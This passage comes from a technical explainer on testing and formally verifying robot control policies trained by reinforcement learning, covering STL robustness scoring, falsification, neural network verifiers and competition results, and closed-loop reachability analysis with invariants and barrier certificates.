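Selecting policies by their test results can also invalidate the limit. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 clean runs. If a team tests 250 such policies, about 12 will pass by luck, though they are no better than the rest, so the policies that pass need new trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers a related case, in which developers have already tuned a system to pass the zero-failure test.

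### Scoring recorded runs against a formula

When a requirement is written in STL, a program can read the log of each run and compute the run's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula. The program can also report the moment that determined the margin, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) call the critical time in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. In the docking example, the critical time is 30 s, when the robot passed 0.35 m from an obstacle, so an engineer should examine that moment first.

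Both margins in the docking formula are in metres, so taking the smaller one makes sense. If the team adds a speed limit and the robot stays 0.02 m/s below it, the minimum becomes 0.02 and the 0.05 m of clearance no longer affects the score, even though a speed and a distance aren't comparable. Dividing each margin by a typical value for its quantity reduces this problem.

A log can also end before a rule's time limit is reached. If a rule gives the robot 60 steps to return to its lane and the log stops ten steps after the robot leaves the lane, the program cannot determine whether the run would have complied. The team has to decide in advance how to count such runs.

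A violated "always" formula stays violated for the rest of the run, so a pass-or-fail result is the same whether the robot violates it once or twenty times. Huang and colleagues therefore reset each check once the robot has recovered, which lets them count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts.

### Scoring, retraining and scoring again

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of scoring in a cycle of evaluation and retraining. People in the role of regulators write safety rules in plain language and translate them by hand into STL. They collect 100 runs from a policy without examining its internals, and a tool called TeLEx scores the runs. Designers then use the scores to change the reward and retrain the policy. For each rule, the regulators report the percentage of runs that comply, the sum of all robustness values (which the paper labels "average performance")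 and the lowest single value.

The first policy drove a kart around one track of the game *Mario Kart*, with no opponents. It had to

- stay below 900 metres per minute: G (speed < 900)
- return within 60 steps whenever it left the track: G (off track ⇒ F[0,60] on track)
- finish a lap within 1,100 steps: F[0,1100] finished

The second skill steered a simulated TurtleBot3 towards random targets in a 5 × 5 m arena. Its lidar inputs and turning actions were like those of the skill in *ROVER*. It had three rules to follow, none of which forbade collisions. After a sharp turn, it had 50 steps to reduce its turning rate to 0.2 or less and keep it there for at least five steps. It had to reach its target within 800 steps. If it came within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it had 50 steps to move away to a distance that the formula gives only as X, without a value.

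The first round of scores showed which rules needed attention, and the designers decided how to change the reward. For the kart, they increased the penalty for long stretches off the track and added one for speeding. Both conflicted with the penalty for slow laps, so the designers relaxed the lap penalty after the regulators gave safety priority over lap time. For the TurtleBot, they increased the penalty for being near obstacles and added a small one for jerky turning.

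| Rule | Runs complying | Sum of robustness | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: stay on track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: timed lap | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| TurtleBot: no long sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: timed arrival | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
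| TurtleBot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

All six improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Sanano and colleagues report them as relative increases, which look large when the starting point is low. The "300% increase" for sharp turns is a rise from 9 to 36 compliant runs, so the retrained robot still broke the rule in 64 runs out of 100.

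The lowest value stayed the same for three of the six rules. For staying on track, this may be because every compliant run scores 1 and every other run scores −19, which would exactly match the sums: 8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740, and 99 − 19 = 80. If so, the score doesn't distinguish a kart that stayed off the track slightly too long from one that never returned. A positive sum also doesn't rule out frequent failures. Before retraining, the 100 TurtleBot runs had a positive sum, although 55 of them lingered near an obstacle.

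The TurtleBot's starting policy had only 500 episodes of training, and Sanano and colleagues describe it as poorly trained and unsafe. The improved policy received a few hundred more episodes under the new reward. No comparison policy received the same extra training under the old reward, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the STL scores.

The kart's 100 successful laps put an upper bound of 3% on its rate of missing the time limit. This bound applies only to that track and those conditions, because they were the same on every lap and only the policy's random choices varied.

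Both TurtleBot policies also ran on a physical robot, at half speed in a 2.5 × 2.5 m enclosure. The original policy often failed to reach its target, and the retrained one succeeded, though it turned more often than in simulation. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the test is a demonstration and can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random runs rarely find rare failures. Falsification instead treats the search as an optimisation problem: find the starting state x₀ and the disturbances u over time that make the robustness of the resulting run as low as possible,

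minimise ρ(φ, run(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u.

Here ρ is the robustness and φ is the requirement. For the docking skill, x₀ could be the robot's starting position and heading, and u could be a passing person's speed at five moments, with the program filling in the speeds between them. The search algorithm chooses values for these eight numbers, the simulator runs the scene, and the STL program computes the robustness. The algorithm uses the result to choose the next eight values, and stops when the robustness becomes negative.

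Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the search with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The inputs are seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds, about 0.4 below the limit. Full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule.

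In the ARCH-COMP 2025 competition, random search failed to find this violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, which learns a simpler model of the system and calculates where that model comes closest to breaking the rule, found it every time, after an average of 4.8 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method, which prompts a language model for each new input, found it on the first simulation in all ten attempts, since the prompt names the throttle and the rule. The benchmarks are public, so they may have been in the language model's training data, and none of them involves a mobile robot or a robot arm.

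If every random attempt used its full budget, the random search completed 15,000 runs without a failure, which would put the failure rate below 0.02%. That limit is valid for drivers who choose pedal settings uniformly at random, so it can't be applied to a driver who floors the accelerator.

Even with a more sophisticated tool, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. On a rule about gear changes, the language model found no violation in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, but FReaK found one after 2.4 simulations on average. Robustness is computed from minimums and maximums over time, so its value can jump or stay flat as the inputs change. A search may settle on a starting position where the robot clears a person by 5 cm and every small change widens the gap, while starting positions on the other side of the room lead to a collision. The zero-failure limit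 doesn't apply, because the search chose its runs deliberately rather than drawing them from the scenario distribution. For the same reason, the number of collisions a search finds can't be used to estimate how often the robot will collide in use.

### How far to trust the checker

Any count of failures depends on who or what judges whether a run failed. Wan and colleagues survey about 150 such "verifiers" for robot policies, meaning anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including a person. They compare verifiers by availability (how easily, early and often they give verdicts) and credibility (how well a high score indicates success at the task), and conclude that credibility falls as availability rises.

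| Who or what judges | Example | Availability | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | an operator who takes over from the robot | slow and costly | subjective or inconsistent judgement |
| Rules and formal methods | an STL score, a check of the final state | cheap and repeatable once the state is known | a wrong rule, state estimate or motion model |
| A trained network | a classifier that recognises a finished task from images | cheap, can score every frame | situations unlike its training data |
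| The policy itself | its uncertainty about the next action | almost free | failures that look familiar to the policy |

The last two rows are evidence for the trade-off. The survey describes tests in which leading multimodal models, used to score robots, classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. A policy's uncertainty measures how familiar a situation looks, but a robot can also fail in familiar situations.

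The second row doesn't fit the survey's trade-off. In a simulator, a distance check takes almost no computation and returns a result at every step, yet the survey credits rule-based and formal methods with the strongest guarantees. Some of these methods even return a result before the robot moves. Having a person watch a video takes a lot of labour, and the person probably can't tell a clearance of 0.28 m from one of 0.32 m. The survey doesn't measure all 150 verifiers on a common scale, so its trade-off is a judgement about four groups. It holds up better as the narrower claim that easily obtained scores from trained networks often lack evidence of their accuracy.

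Such evidence should be reported with its uncertainty. If a checker agrees with people on 90 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is about 82% to 95%. Wan and colleagues note that studies usually report only the rate, without an interval. They propose nine measurements, including separate rates for failures the checker passes and successes it rejects.

A checker can also become less accurate once engineers train a policy against it, because training favours behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a second set of checkers not used in training. If the training checker shows a gain of 40 percentage points and the others show 10, only a quarter of the gain carries over. Sanano and colleagues used the same STL rules to guide retraining and to judge the result, so a separate count of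 collisions would have been a useful second check.

A rule can be checked exactly in simulation but only approximately on hardware, where the robot has to infer positions from its cameras. Suppose a cup must end up within 2 cm of its goal and the estimated distance can be wrong by 1 cm. A reading of 1 cm or less then guarantees success, a reading above 3 cm guarantees failure, and anything in between is undecided. Huang and colleagues write that a hardware version of their checks would need force sensing, pose tracking and object recognition, along with a measurement of how errors in these affect the verdicts.

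Those errors affect the upper limit on the failure rate. If a camera-based checker misses half of all failures at random, 100 runs with no recorded failure give an upper limit of 5.9%, compared with 3.0% for a checker that misses none. If it misses every failure in which the gripper hides the cup, even 3,000 runs with no recorded failure give no upper limit on how often that kind of failure happens.

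## Proving properties of the policy network

Three thousand runs without a failure test the policy only on the observations that occurred in them. But a trained policy is a fixed formula that always gives the same three scores for the same nine input numbers. A program can therefore work out what the policy does over whole ranges of observations, including ones that no test produced.

### The question a verifier answers

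A verification query consists of the network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The verifier looks for an input x that meets both:

P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

Q normally describes the forbidden output, so any such x is a counterexample. Amir and colleagues wrote their TurtleBot query for an obstacle straight ahead roughly like this:

- P: the centre beam reads 0.135 to 0.185 m, the other six beams read 0.2 to 1 m, and the robot has not yet reached the target, which may lie in any direction.
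- Q: "forward" scores higher than "left" and higher than "right".

The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, so a reading of 0.135 m means contact. One forward step covers 5 cm, which closes the gap to any obstacle in this range.

SAT (short for "satisfiable") means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds for every input in P. If the time limit runs out first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

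A verifier is sound if its UNSAT answers are always right. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches SAT or UNSAT. Some fast tools are sound but incomplete because they compute rough bounds on the output and return "unknown" when the bounds are inconclusive.

### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with a single input, the distance d to an obstacle, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let

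y = ReLU(2d − 1) − ReLU(d)

be the score for driving forward minus the score for turning. The goal is to prove that forward never outscores turning, so Q is y > 0.

The simplest method, interval bounds, propagates the range of d through each operation. The term 2d − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2d − 1) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(d). Their difference therefore lies in [−1, 1], which neither proves nor disproves the property because that interval contains both allowed and forbidden values. The bounds are loose because they let d be 1 in one term and 0 in the other.

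The left-hand neuron switches on at d = 0.5, so we split the range there. Below 0.5 that neuron outputs zero, so y = −d, which lies between −0.5 and 0. Above 0.5 both neurons are on, so y = (2d − 1) − d = d − 1, which also lies between −0.5 and 0. Both pieces satisfy y ≤ 0, so the answer is UNSAT.

The proof works because it treats each piece as a straight line. With plain intervals, the splitting would never finish, because the upper bound on the last piece, from 1 − h to 1, is 1 − (1 − h) = h, which stays above zero however small the piece gets.

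Many modern tools bound each ReLU with straight lines from the start. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. With z = 2d − 1, that line equals d, so y ≤ d − d = 0 and the proof needs no split. Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splitting. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools in this annual contest compute such linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with a search called branch-and-bound.

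Branch-and-bound starts by computing bounds for the whole of P. If they rule out the forbidden output, the proof is complete. If a trial input produces the forbidden output, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the program splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a neuron, assuming the neuron is on in one branch and off in the other. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Halving each of nine inputs once gives 512 boxes, which is manageable, but the same approach is infeasible for an image with thousands of inputs.

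Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) instead treat "this neuron is on" as a logical statement and use a separate procedure to check whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution. NeuralSAT, another competitor, also records the conflicts it finds. For example, if neuron 3 cannot be on while neuron 7 is off, it skips every later combination that contains that pair. Marabou, the verifier in the TurtleBot study, combines the simplex method for linear inequalities with bounding and splitting.

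### Why some queries take exponential time

Answering such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

A ReLU network is linear once the on/off state of every neuron is known, so a standard linear program can quickly check whether a matching input exists.

Finding a solution is hard because such queries can encode logic puzzles. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy them all. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. One possible encoding writes true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Requiring the toy function with its sign reversed, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),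 to be zero for each variable rules out in-between values such as 0.5, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. An input that makes all these terms zero exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for every ReLU query would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody has found one.

The theorem is about the worst case, and queries about trained networks are often much easier. A verifier has to consider separate cases only for undecided neurons, which are on for some inputs within P and off for others. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

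### Choosing among 780 policies

The TurtleBot study used verification for model selection, which means choosing one policy from a pool of apparently equal candidates. Amir and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms: PPO; Double DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the highest-valued one; and Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly from the rewards it collects. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five versions per seed after different amounts of training, giving 260 policies.

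Three of the six checks concern collisions and the other three concern endless turning. Because the policy is deterministic, a robot that turns right, then left, and gets the same readings again will repeat the two moves forever. It will also loop forever if it makes 12 turns of 30° in one direction, since these bring it back to its starting angle.

To check a sequence of turns, the verifier must analyze one copy of the network per turn. A full circle requires twelve copies, which contain 384 hidden neurons instead of 32, and many of these queries ran out of time. The table gives the number of policies with a violation. Each entry is out of 260, except in the full-circle rows, which also give how many queries the verifier answered.

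| Violation | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Endless right–left turning | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left circle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right circle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

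Of the 28 policies that passed all three collision checks, 24 came from PPO and 4 from Reinforce. PPO did worse than Reinforce on right–left turning, but the only two policies that passed all six checks came from PPO.

More training sometimes made a policy lose a good property. Amir and colleagues found 21 seeds for Double DQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO where an earlier version of the policy could not enter a full circle but a later one could.

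Safety checks alone can also favour useless policies, since a robot that never drives forward can't fail a collision check. The team therefore used the verifier to measure each policy's "bravery", the smallest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which it will still drive forward. A binary search over the centre beam's range found this distance to within 1 cm. One of the two remaining policies would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m, so it may fail to reach a target near a wall.

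Unlike a clean test record, an UNSAT answer from a sound verifier remains just as reliable when a team selects from hundreds of candidates. But the UNSAT answers in this study prove something weaker than the collision property as stated in words. The team counted a violation only if "forward" beat the alternatives by more than a set margin, which they call slack. They chose the margin so that, in about 75% of sampled decisions, the winning action led by less. A policy can therefore pass the check and still drive into the obstacle if "forward" wins by no more than the margin. The loop checks used the same margin divided by the number of steps. The 752 policies that failed a collision check do violate the property, but some of the 28 that passed may also collide.

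The gradient-based search missed a third of the collision violations overall. It found 53% of them for Double DQN, 58% for PPO and 88% for Reinforce. It took 40 steps of 0.01 from a single starting point, the middle of each input range. For comparison, the search used to weed out easy counterexamples from one competition benchmark of vision transformers ran 100 steps from 1,000 starting points. More starting points would probably have narrowed the gap in the TurtleBot study.

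The paper doesn't report how many trials the team ran when it reproduced such failures on the physical TurtleBot, so the hardware test provides no estimate of how often a counterexample leads to a failure on the real robot.

### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose a policy passes all three collision checks with no slack at all. It can still drive straight into a wall.

Suppose the robot squarely faces a flat wall and its centre beam reads 0.20 m. None of the three checks applies, because each requires one beam to read 0.185 m or less. If the policy drives the robot one step forward, the centre beam reads 0.15 m, and the beams 30° to either side read 0.15 / cos 30° ≈ 0.173 m. Each check also requires the other six beams to read at least 0.2 m, so again none applies, and another step forward hits the wall.

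The 0.2 m limit is meant to exclude positions where the robot has no room to turn, but it also excludes most flat walls at close range. Widening P would close this gap, but one-step properties can always combine badly in ways nobody listed. Proving that a whole journey is safe requires a model of how each action changes the next readings.

P can also be too wide, because it is a box in which each of the nine inputs varies independently. A robot facing a flat wall 0.18 m away would read about 0.18 m in the centre, then 0.21, 0.36 and 1 m towards each side. These readings are one point in the box, and a building with only long straight walls would never produce most of the other points.

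An UNSAT answer remains valid despite these impossible readings, because a property that holds for the whole box also holds for the readings that can occur. A SAT answer is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may be an impossible reading. An engineer can remove such readings from P by describing the building more exactly, but the proof then applies only while the building matches that description, and an object as small as a coat stand left in the corridor can invalidate it.

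### Measuring the unsafe volume

The check returns SAT whether a policy chooses the forbidden action in a tiny part of P or almost everywhere in it. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced ProVe, a method that instead reports a violation rate, the share of P's volume in which the network violates the property. The paper applied ProVe to mapless navigation, trajectory generation for robot arms and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

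Suppose that in the toy network the score for turning must beat the score for driving forward by at least 0.25, so that y ≤ −0.25. Since y = −d up to 0.5 and y = d − 1 after that, the requirement holds for d in the interval [0.25, 0.75], the safe region, and fails elsewhere. The violation rate is 50%, but the safe region can't be located from that percentage alone.

An exact calculation splits the input region P until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volumes. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, show that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which is the counting version of NP-complete and at least as hard. Even for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took more than three hours.

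A faster method, ε-ProVe, estimates where the safe regions are by sampling. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe how it works:

1. Draw n random inputs from a box and compute by how much each satisfies or violates the property.
2. If all of them satisfy it, label the box safe. If all of them violate it, label the box unsafe.
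3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half along one input and start again with each half.
4. Stop when the boxes reach a minimum size ε. Boxes that are still mixed at that point don't count as safe.

On one of the two-input networks, the method took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the volume; the exact safe share is 79.1%. On a navigation policy with 22 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and five actions, it took about a minute to find 545 safe boxes covering 64.7%. The true share, estimated from a million random samples, is about 67.6%. For another navigation policy, the method labelled the whole of P safe, and VeriNet, a conventional verifier, confirmed that there were no violations.

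That confirmation matters because ε-ProVe's own guarantee is statistical. It follows from the same arithmetic as the failure limit for clean test runs. If at least a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the property, the chance that n random inputs all miss the violations is at most Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, that chance is about 1 in 40 million. It has to be this small because the guarantee must hold for all the boxes together. Marzari and colleagues calculate that 3,250 samples per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of any box labelled safe then violates the property.

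When there are many inputs, a violating region that fills only 0.5% of a box's volume can still span much of each input's range. With nine inputs, a corner that covers half of every range takes up 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%, of the box. With 22 inputs, a corner could cover 78% of every range and still fit within the 0.5%. The method may therefore label a box safe even though the policy fails whenever all the sensor readings fall within such a corner.

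Unlike an UNSAT answer, this guarantee also weakens when a team selects from many policies. If a team ran ε-ProVe on 780 policies, each with 99.9% confidence, it could expect up to 0.78 wrong results on average. The team could remove this doubt by using sampling to find promising boxes and then proving each one with a conventional verifier, if the verifier can finish in the time available.

Even an exact volume isn't a probability of failure, because ProVe and ε-ProVe weigh all parts of P equally, while a robot encounters some readings constantly and others never. The unsafe 0.5% might consist of readings from a doorway the robot uses 20 times a day, while a policy with a violation rate of 30% might fail mainly on combinations of readings that never occur in a real room. The ProVe paper's abstract calls the violation rate a good way to evaluate the safety of trained models. That is reasonable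 for ranking policies on the same P, but converting the rate into expected collisions requires data on which observations the robot encounters.

### How large a network can be

The verification competition gives the best picture of current limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. A simple baseline, which tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

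Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and proposers often choose queries that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the 94% doesn't predict how often verification will succeed on a new robot policy. The benchmarks are more useful for showing how network size relates to the range of inputs a query covers. The table adds the TurtleBot policy for comparison.

| Network | Inputs | Weights and biases | Range that a query covers |
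|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot policy | 9 | 483 | most of the range of almost every input |
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | part of the possible flight states |
| MetaRoom, indoor object recognition | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | camera movements of about 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet-16, image classification | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all pixels of an image |

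Current tools can readily verify a small policy with a few sensor inputs. The original ACAS Xu queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished; the neural network verification competition now allows 116 seconds for each. Current tools can also handle networks with millions of weights, but only for queries about tiny neighbourhoods around individual images.

For a robot with a camera, these neighbourhoods are too small to be very useful. The MetaRoom queries allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025°, and any moving robot shakes its camera more than that. Other queries let every pixel change slightly. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, classifies 83.5% of its 32 × 32 images correctly. When every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the verifier can guarantee a correct answer for 66.0%. Across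 six networks of this type, 2,994 of 60,000 queries were undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for the worst network. The HIL-SERL manipulation policies use images with 16 times as many pixels and were not designed for verification.

Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The count includes missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no recorded incorrect results. But the organisers can usually detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they know the answer in advance. A robotics team can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the counterexample.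 For UNSAT it has to trust the tool, so it makes sense to repeat important proofs with a second verifier. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require UNSAT proofs from every tool.

Engineers can get around the size limit by dividing a large policy so that only a small part needs a proof, or by replacing the image with a simpler input. A competition benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera takes the second approach by putting a generator network in front of the controller. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one, with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a query can cover a range of positions instead of a single image. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, which may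 not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

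## Proving safety of policy and robot motion together

The TurtleBot checks missed a head-on approach to a flat wall because they covered only one forward step at a time. Proving that the robot never hits the wall requires a closed-loop model of policy, motion and sensing, because each movement changes the sensor readings that the policy uses to make its next decision.

### Computing every place the robot can reach

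The reachable set contains every state that the model can enter from given starting states within a given time. A state is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. A program computes the reachable set by beginning with all the starting states and repeating four steps:

1. Work out every observation the policy could receive in the current set.
2. Bound every action the policy could choose for those observations.
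3. Apply the equations of motion to the states and actions.
4. Enclose the results, including all positions between two decisions, in a new set that leaves none of them out.

If none of these sets overlaps an obstacle, no run of the model can hit one within that time.

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and driving straight at it. Ten times a second, it sets its speed to v = 0.5d metres per second, so each step changes the distance to d' = d − 0.1v. At the start, d is between 1.0 and 1.2.

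The simplest calculation treats distance and speed as separate intervals. The speed lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the robot covers between 0.05 and 0.06 m. The new distance is then at least 1.0 − 0.06 = 0.94 m and at most 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 m. But the lower bound pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed, and the policy chooses 0.6 only when the robot is 1.2 m away. Substituting the policy into the update preserves the dependence of speed on distance and gives d' = 0.95d, which lies between 0.95 and 1.14 m.

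| Step | Separate intervals (m) | Dependence kept (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.94 to 1.15 | 0.95 to 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| 24 | −0.001 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

The difference between the columns is over-approximation error. The true range shrinks by 5% per step, while the interval range widens by 5%. After 24 steps, the interval calculation can no longer rule out a collision, although the robot is still at least 29 cm from the wall. An over-approximation never misses a collision, so a proof based on one is sound. But when the computed set overlaps an obstacle, the collision may be real or may result only from the over-approximation.

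One remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and follow each piece separately. In this example, halving the size of the pieces extends the proof by about seven steps, and a proof for 60 steps needs 41 pieces. If a robot had four state variables and each had to be cut into 41 pieces, the program would have to follow about 2.8 million boxes.

Set representations that record how the quantities depend on each other are usually better. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The starting distance becomes d = 1.1 + 0.1e, where e is one of these unknowns. The policy then gives v = 0.55 + 0.05e, and the update gives d' = 1.045 + 0.095e, or 0.95 to 1.14. The subtraction is exact because the same e appears in both terms.

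Undecided ReLU neurons reintroduce some error. If a neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 1, a zonotope can enclose its output as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where the new unknown e₂ covers the gap between the straight line and the ReLU. Every undecided neuron adds such a term at every decision. Taylor models use a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remainder, so they can also follow curved motion, such as when a robot's sideways movement depends on the sine of its heading.

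Boxes have another weakness, called the wrapping effect. A square turned by 45° needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to contain it. If the motion then turns that box back by 45°, the next box is twice as wide as the original square, even though the robot's position is no less certain than before. Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools for neural controllers relied on boxes and often had large errors of this kind. Later tools, such as Sherlock and newer versions of Verisig, use Taylor models instead.

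### What reachability tools can prove today

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. One problem is a small navigation skill trained with RL. The robot starts somewhere in a 0.2 × 0.2 square and must avoid a 1 × 1 obstacle and be inside a 1 × 1 goal area after 6 s, or 30 decisions. The problem has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first had standard RL training. The second trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, to make it less sensitive to small changes.

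| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s, with 640 pieces | proved in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | proved in 33 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA completed the proof about 180 times faster when the controller had been trained for robustness. The competition includes only one network trained this way and one trained without it, so the size of that gain may not carry over to other skills, but the robust controller was easier to verify with every tool that was tried on both.

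These proofs cover very little of what the robot might do. The starting heading and speed are exactly zero, the obstacle never moves, and the controller receives the robot's exact position, heading and speed. A 4 × 4 room contains 400 such starting squares for a single heading and speed. None of the 12 problems includes a lidar or a camera. For the TurtleBot policy, the first step of the loop would also need a map and a formula for all nine inputs at every position.

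Safety is harder to prove when the policy makes more decisions. Balancing a pole on a cart for 10 s takes 500 decisions at 50 per second. CORA was the only tool to report a proof for this task, and only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four variables, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 s and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range one hundredth as wide.

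Verification of the second RL-trained skill, docking a spacecraft, remains unsolved. For 40 s, the spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from its docking target. JuliaReach could prove that it does so only after the tool's developers halved the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, but CORA's reachable set also exploded while its simulated runs looked stable, so the speed limit is probably not the only problem. All the networks in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

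### Invariants and certificates for unlimited time

A proof that covers only the first 6 seconds doesn't rule out a later crash. Suppose training had produced the policy v = 0.5d + 0.001, which is always 1 mm/s faster than the original. A 6-second proof would succeed, but the robot would touch the wall after about 12 s.

A proof of safety with no time limit can use an invariant, which is a set of states that the model never leaves once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no collision states, the model never collides. To prove that a set is an invariant, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, because each later step starts where the previous one ended.

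The set d > 0 is invariant under the original policy, because d' = 0.95d is positive whenever d is. The speed is constant between decisions, so the distance falls steadily from d to 0.95d and stays positive. The faster policy fails this check because the next distance after d = 0.0001 m is negative.

The invariant must also match the requirement. If the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from the wall, the original policy is unsafe, since a step from 0.3 m ends at 0.285 m. With v = 0.5(d − 0.3), the set d ≥ 0.3 is invariant, because the distance beyond 0.3 m shrinks by 5% per step and never becomes negative.

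For a robot with a heading and several speeds, it is hard to write down such a set directly. A barrier certificate describes it with a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) < 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) < 0, then B(x') < 0 for the next state x'.

The function B(d) = −d meets all three conditions in the wall example. In continuous time, a common form of the third condition requires B to decrease wherever B = 0, so that no run can cross the boundary.

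A Lyapunov function V shows that the robot approaches a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with every step that starts away from the target, so V(x') < V(x). In the wall example, V(d) = d² works for the target d = 0, which is the wall itself, because V(d') = 0.9025d². The robot keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it, so the barrier certificate and the Lyapunov function are both valid. A skill such as docking usually needs both kinds of proof, with the dock as the target.

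In practice, a program checks these conditions only within a bounded region. A run could lower V at every step and still leave the region, after which nothing guarantees that V keeps falling. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states where V is below a level c, chosen small enough that every state with V below c lies inside the region.

### Training a certificate and checking it

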